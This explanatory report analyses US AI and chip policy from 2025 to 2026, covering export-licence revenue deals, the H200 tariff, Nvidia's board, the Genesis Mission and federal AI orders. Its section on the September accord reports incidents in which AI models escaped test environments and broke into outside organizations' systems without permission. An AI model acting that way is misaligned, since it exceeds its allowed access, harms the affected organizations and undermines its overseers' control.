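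The deal also drew objections from people who usually favor business. Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told the Associated Press that 15 percent of sales revenue is a tax whatever officials call it, and predicted that the arrangement would not last. Peter Boockvar, a Wall Street investor, wrote to clients that he prayed "for the sake of American free market capitalism" that it would stop there. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies, and in December 2025 Trump extended it to a stronger chip for a larger share of the revenue.

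### The H200 and the import tariff

The new chip was the H200. It and the H100 had been Nvidia's best-selling AI chips worldwide until the Blackwell generation. Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 in China if the government got 25 percent, and he announced similar terms for AMD and for Intel, in which the government now owned shares.

Under a rule effective January 15, 2026, BIS judges license applications to sell chips like the H200 to China case by case, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It previously presumed that it would refuse them. The seller must certify that there is enough supply for American customers, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and take precautions about who buys the chips and who can use them remotely.

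The rule itself did not set the price. Trump did that in a proclamation on January 14 that imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips. The two measures work together:

1. TSMC makes the H200s in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to send them to the United States for testing.
2. Nvidia owes the 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the country.
3. After the tests, Nvidia can ship the chips to its licensed customers in China.

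Trump exempted chips for American data centers, for research and development, for the public sector and for uses outside data centers, and the administration can add other exemptions. In practice, the tariff falls almost entirely on chips bound for China.

This design gives the government a better defense against the claim that it violates the fee ban, because customs officers collect an import duty and BIS charges nothing to consider the application. Dong replies that the government has only changed where it collects the money. A judge who reads the statute literally could side with the government, but one who looks at how the system works would probably agree with Dong, since a licensed seller cannot avoid the tariff.

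The tariff also has a statutory basis, which the 15 percent deal lacked. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. Trump said the threat was the country's dependence on foreign chips to meet its own demand, but he exempted nearly all the chips that meet that demand. The H200s he taxed enter the United States only because his administration requires them to pass through the country on their way to China.

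The new arrangement is more vulnerable to an Export Clause challenge than the old one. The H20 could go from Taiwan to China without entering the United States, while the H200 has to be exported from the United States. Routing the chips through the country lets the government call the charge an import duty, which the Constitution allows. Dong argues that a court would ask whether the charge is in substance a tax on exporting, and cites an old Supreme Court decision against a tax on insurance for export voyages.

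Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue over licences they want. Dong suggests other possible plaintiffs, including cloud companies that would lose Chinese customers, AI developers whose Chinese rivals would get better chips, and buyers who would wait longer for their own orders. States such as California might also sue because the payments would reduce the profits they tax. But most of these injuries depend on substantial sales to China, and so few sales have happened that a plaintiff would have trouble proving harm.

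### What the charges take from $1 billion of sales

The 15 percent deal would give the government $150 million on $1 billion of H20 sales, leaving Nvidia $850 million before costs. The tariff would raise $250 million on $1 billion of H200 sales, but only if the chips' customs value were also $1 billion.

That condition matters because the deal takes a share of revenue, while the tariff applies to the value of the goods when they enter the country. If Nvidia brought in chips with a customs value of $600 million and sold them in China for $1 billion, the tariff would raise $150 million, the same as the 15 percent deal. At a lower customs value, it would raise less. Nvidia also owes the tariff when the chips arrive, even if the Chinese sale later falls through.

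### Whether sales make China dependent

The main security objection is that a payment does not make a sale safer. A Chinese developer can do the same things with an H200 whether or not the US Treasury got a quarter of its value, and if the sale is safe, security gives no reason to charge. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, called the 15 percent deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls". Scissors compared giving up security for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget. The licences also require checks on customers and remote users, which could reduce the risk if BIS enforces them.

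According to the Congressional Research Service, some former officials are concerned that the United States used to reject Chinese efforts to negotiate over export controls but has now traded them for concessions and revenue. China could reasonably conclude that the United States would trade away other controls too.

Nvidia and other supporters of the sales reply that Chinese companies will build on American technology if they can buy it and on Chinese technology if they cannot. Nvidia compares the situation to 5G, where it says America lost its leadership in telecommunications. The argument has some merit, because every Chinese developer who uses Nvidia's chips is one fewer customer for Huawei, which makes the rival Ascend chips. But a charge on the sales works against this aim by making the American chips more expensive or less profitable to sell.

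Critics answer that China already has a policy of technological self-reliance and restricts foreign firms once its own can replace them. In their view, American chips fill a gap while Chinese manufacturers catch up. Beijing's response to the licences fits the critics' account better than Nvidia's.

### What China has bought

After Washington approved the H20, Chinese officials raised security concerns about it and effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of a 2020 antitrust review. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Beijing may be using such complaints to press for better chips and for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which China needs to make its own AI chips.

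Nvidia has also struggled to sell the H200 in China. In February 2026, the US government granted it a licence to sell small amounts. By May, BIS had cleared sales to more than 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). In its November filing, Nvidia forecast about $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data center computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's summary, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

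The tariff can't have raised much from the H200, although Nvidia may have sold some despite the forecast. The company's quarterly revenue doubled in a year with little revenue from China, which weakens the claim that it needs the Chinese market. Supporters of the sales can still point to the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in a single quarter before the April restriction. Chinese companies wanted the chips then, and perhaps still do, but Beijing decides whether they can import them.

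### The rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced Nvidia chip may still be able to rent one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to restrict this by limiting chip exports to most of the world and Chinese access to foreign cloud services. The Trump administration dropped the rule within months but kept an older requirement that exporters get a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, even when the chips are going somewhere else. BIS (2026) restated that requirement in guidance in May.

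On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a 132-page rule on overseas data centers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as an attempt to stop companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, from training advanced models on American chips. Data centers and chip exporters have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a higher risk of chips being diverted. Companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the licences.

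BIS issued the rule without advance notice or public comment, relying on the same 2018 act that bans licence fees. It took effect on November 19, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). House Democrats are seeking records on whether officials mishandled an investigation into the possible diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore. The administration has restored part of what it had repealed. It now restricts renting abroad but permits some direct sales to China in exchange for payment.

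### Trump and Nvidia's board

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from sales of certain AI chips to China in exchange for export licenses. The agreement covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government receiving 25%.

Trump, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials then spent a weekend lobbying for Huang's return, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Osmonbekov cites. On Sunday, November 22, Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back. The board met that night and announced on Monday that it had voted unanimously to do so. "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," Trump told CNBC. "And I convinced them." According to *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026), he did not say whether he had joined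 the meeting but said he was "represented" there.

Trump said the directors had asked about the national security threat and the government had given them assurances based on "everything we know". He also said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence that Huang had acted unlawfully. But investigations were still under way. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised to keep cooperating with the government's inquiries and to continue its own into whether foreign intelligence had targeted Huang.

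Trump's second assurance to the board is harder to defend. He told the Journal he had promised the directors that his administration would not punish Nvidia for any breaches of export-control or securities law if they took Huang back. The Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company at the time. A week earlier, BIS had tightened the rules on AI chips, of which Nvidia is the leading seller. In public, Trump urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export-control compliance, but such an investigation matters less if the government has promised not to act on what it finds.

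The White House defends the intervention by saying that Huang is too important to lose. "We have to protect our geniuses," its communications director, Steven Cheung, told Fortune. Huang may be that important to Nvidia, whose shares had fallen after the resignation, and Jones said that the return was in the stockholders' best interests. But the directors could have weighed Huang's value without an offer of leniency. Trump also had money at stake. He held between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, though the White House says that outside advisers manage his holdings without his direction.

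### A possible stake in Nvidia

Trump did all this without the government owning any of Nvidia. On November 24, he told the New York Post that he had thought about asking for a stake but had not raised it, and that it was "probably not too late" (Faisal, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*, 2026). A week later, senior White House officials told the news site Semafor that his comments "should be taken seriously" (Primack, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, 2026). By December 1, Trump had not taken the idea to Nvidia, and no one had given a size, price or timetable for a stake (EconoTimes, *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal*, 2026).

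The argument that taxpayers deserve shares in return for their money would be hard to apply to Nvidia. The government paid for its Intel shares with grants it had already awarded, while Nvidia is so profitable that it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in a single quarter. Primack thinks Trump has a different kind of leverage over Nvidia, through Huang, and that any new directors would probably be loyal to Huang and therefore to Trump. A stake would also give the government a financial interest in the sales that BIS is supposed to police.

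Primack expects Congress to scrutinize any deal, because members of both parties are frustrated with Huang and the White House. On December 1, House members accused Huang of being evasive in closed-door testimony. Senator Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, threatened to subpoena Lutnick for backing out of an appearance before the Senate Banking Committee, and Lutnick then agreed to testify.

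## November 2025 to late 2026: the Genesis Mission and new federal orders on AI

In November 2025, AI companies were expecting an executive order against state AI laws. On November 24, Trump instead signed one creating the Genesis Mission, a federal research program, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. He signed the order on state laws in December, and two more orders on AI in June and September 2026.

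### What the Genesis Mission order requires

The Genesis Mission is fairly traditional industrial policy, in which the government chooses scientific problems, pays for research and opens its laboratories to partners. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs it, wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud computing, federal and private scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots can run experiments. A team looking for a new battery material, for example, could train a model on federal data and have an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) propose candidates. A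 robotic laboratory could then make and test the best ones, and the team could use the results to improve the model.

Trump set these deadlines, counted from the day he signed:

- 60 days (January 23, 2026): propose at least 20 national science and technology challenges
- 90 days (February 22): identify the computing, storage and networks available
- 120 days (March 24): choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more
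- 240 days (July 22): review which laboratories can run AI-directed experiments
- 270 days (August 21): "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge
- one year (November 24): report to the president on progress and results

Trump left most of the terms for companies to the Secretary. Companies that use the platform must pass vetting and follow common rules on data access and cybersecurity, as well as the laws on classified information, privacy and export controls. The Secretary must also write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and a policy on who owns, licenses and sells the results, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. Ownership could be hard to settle, because one discovery might depend on federal data, a company's model and a university's laboratory. Trump did not ask for shares, as he had with Intel, or a percentage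 of sales, as he had with Nvidia.

### The first year of the Genesis Mission

In March 2026, the department offered $293 million for research on 21 of the challenges on its list. According to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), it received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks and has since expanded the list from 26 challenges to 33. By October, it had selected 297 projects at 369 institutions. Graham (2026) reports in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* that October's awards included $159 million for larger "Phase II" projects and $96 million for early-career researchers.

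It is harder to tell whether the department met the deadline for the platform. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that the department unveiled the platform during the first year. That does not necessarily mean the department showed it working on one of the challenges, and the order required only an attempt, subject to available money. The department did bring a new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year. Trump did not require the department to publish its inventories or annual report, so outsiders have little way to check the other dates.

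About 70 organizations had joined the program's consortium by November 2026, up from about 40 in July. Industry partners have committed $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, through computing time, access to models and tokens (the units of text AI companies bill for). Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*. In-kind pledges are hard to value because an hour of computing may cost a company much less than it charges customers.

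Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. In late November, the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on December 11. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a shortage of money was keeping the mission from having the impact it should.

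Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. That money has to come from budgets that Congress controls, so other research may lose funding. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

The projects the department highlights are still mostly promises. Idaho National Laboratory leads a group of 32 partners that will apply AI to designing, licensing and operating nuclear plants. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads another project aiming to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. Researchers will be able to check fairly easily whether the grid project meets its goal. Doubling the productivity of American science is much harder to measure, and one year is too short to judge it.

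### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

In early December, Trump announced the order against state AI laws as "One Rule", warning on social media that state regulation would leave American leadership in AI "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" (Nelson 2026, *The mirage of AI deregulation*). He signed it on December 11 under the title *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

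A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the laws it considers onerous. States with such laws risk losing whatever is left of their share of a $42 billion federal broadband program after they have paid to build networks. Trump also told other agencies to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that agree not to pass such laws, or not to enforce existing ones while the grant lasts.

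The order also called for a proposal that Congress set a national standard overriding conflicting state laws, except those on certain subjects, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but that did not change any state's law. Companies have to comply with a state AI law until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state drops it. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is also an obstacle to the interstate commerce argument. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. The funding conditions are open to challenge too, because agencies can add only the conditions that Congress has allowed.

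Trump used federal power to reduce regulation because states had made the rules, and they don't answer to him. He could repeal Biden's order himself, but to remove a state's rules he has to sue the state or put pressure on its budget. If he succeeds, AI companies will face fewer rules and states will lose some of their power to govern.

Free-market supporters of a single national rule argue that complying with up to 50 different laws is costly, especially for small companies. They also argue that a developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rules for everyone. California's legislators would then be making policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out.

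The free-market argument for letting states set their own AI rules is that states compete with one another. A state that regulates badly can lose businesses to its neighbors, and other states can learn from its mistake. This competition doesn't check a bad national rule, and a later Congress could make a light national rule much stricter. But competition works less well when a state's law covers everyone who sells there, because a company can't avoid the law by moving its headquarters.

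The December order fits neither argument well, because it gives companies no national rule to follow and punishes states for experimenting. It also gives the Commerce Department the kind of discretion over states that worried the Reason Foundation when it reviewed the AI Action Plan.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order also prohibits the government from using it to create a mandatory licence or approval process.

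The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, must develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. A model that scores above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA does the testing, according to *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* on the German news site heise online, and participating developers can ask in advance whether a model in development is likely to qualify. The government also wants to help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to models so they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

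The rest of the order is mostly about cybersecurity. The Treasury Department must set up a voluntary clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting hacking and fraud that involve AI.

Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft order on AI safety, written partly in response to Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous to release publicly. Trump's order asks for more than Biden's did, but compliance is voluntary. Cameron describes Biden's approach as voluntary too, but Biden had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Biden's order did not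 ask them to hand over the models before release, though the AI Safety Institute, a government body, arranged voluntary early access to new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

The June order reverses the administration's hands-off approach to examining models before release, but not its opposition to regulating them. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump still credits American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

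Companies may not feel free to refuse, and heise online calls them "voluntold". The same government buys their software, controls exports of the chips that some of them sell, and had used unpaid grants to pressure Intel. A company that declines might reasonably worry about its next contract, even if no official mentions it. The arrangement also benefits developers, since the NSA may find a dangerous capability that they missed.

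From a free-market point of view, the ban on mandatory licensing is the best part of the order. Licensing would let officials keep a product off the market and favor companies that can afford to wait. Selecting trusted partners is harder to defend on those grounds. A bank or security firm with early access to a powerful model can fix its systems before its competitors can, and the order gives officials a say in which firms get that advantage. The American Action Forum raises a similar objection to federal shareholdings, that the government favors particular firms.

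### The September 2026 order and accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* and a separate accord with six AI companies. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but under the order it covers everything that federal law already defines as AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, except in existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress. Nine days later, the Department of Energy used the term in the title of an announcement, *Energy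 Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The order doesn't change what any company may do, but Congress could do so by adopting a new legal definition that covers more or fewer systems than the present law.

The accord deals with safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

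1. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not break into outside systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
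4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The part about break-ins came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

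A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission might still act if a company misled the public about its audits, but companies may have little fear of that now that the AI Action Plan has called for a review of the commission's cases.

Self-policing also depends on executives listening to their own staff. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor and a board committee could help with this problem if they were independent and the company gave them the facts, but the accord gives the government no way to check either condition.

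Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The accord allows for later laws or regulations based on the same measures.

That possibility gives free-market supporters a reason to be cautious about an accord they might otherwise welcome. Voluntary standards are easier to change than regulations, and companies know more about their models than officials do. But the companies writing these standards are among the largest in the industry. If Congress later turned their standards into law, smaller competitors would have to pay for audits and committees designed for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

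### The dispute over the word "deregulation"

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the September event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Alondra Nelson and Brian Chen had challenged this kind of description in January 2026, before the June and September measures existed.

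Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, wrote in the journal Science that the administration was presenting "one of the most interventionist approaches to technology governance" in a generation as deregulation. The December order is Nelson's main example, because Trump described a large claim of federal authority over the states as the removal of red tape. A published abstract of the article describes the approach as "hyper-regulation" and lists other tools, including investments in private firms, immigration controls and research funding. Nelson objects that these tools rely on officials' discretion and leave the public few ways to hold those officials to account.

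Chen's brief came out six days later, on January 21, according to Data & Society's *One Year Later*. Chen focuses more on the intervention's purpose, which the brief calls "derisking". Governments usually derisk fields that are short of money, such as clean energy, but the largest technology firms invested about $342 billion in AI and data centers in 2025, and their problem was uncertain returns. Chen cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that $5 trillion of AI infrastructure would need $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to give investors a 10 percent return.

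Trump issued separate orders on data centers, coal and nuclear power that encourage agencies to use categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of project from detailed environmental review. These exclusions remove a rule and also make projects safer for investors, since neighbors have fewer chances to delay them. This helps to explain why deregulation and state support so often appear together. The administration believes that limiting these delays benefits the country, but Chen considers it harmful to communities.

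"Hyper-regulation" is too strong if regulation means rules that bind private companies. The administration repealed the main federal reporting duty on frontier developers, prohibited licensing under the June order and accepted voluntary promises in September. An AI developer has fewer federal rules to follow than it did in 2024. A chipmaker, however, may have to pay a charge on its sales to China or accept the government as a shareholder. Nelson is right that "deregulation" poorly describes the administration's policy as a whole, and the December order increases federal power even if every company it affects ends up with fewer rules.

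The vice president's description is accurate but omits the disadvantage of working with companies informally. A company can read a regulation, plan around it and challenge it in court, but would find it much harder to challenge a request from an official who also controls its contracts or export licences. Free-market critics of the Intel deal made the same complaint about discretion that Nelson did.
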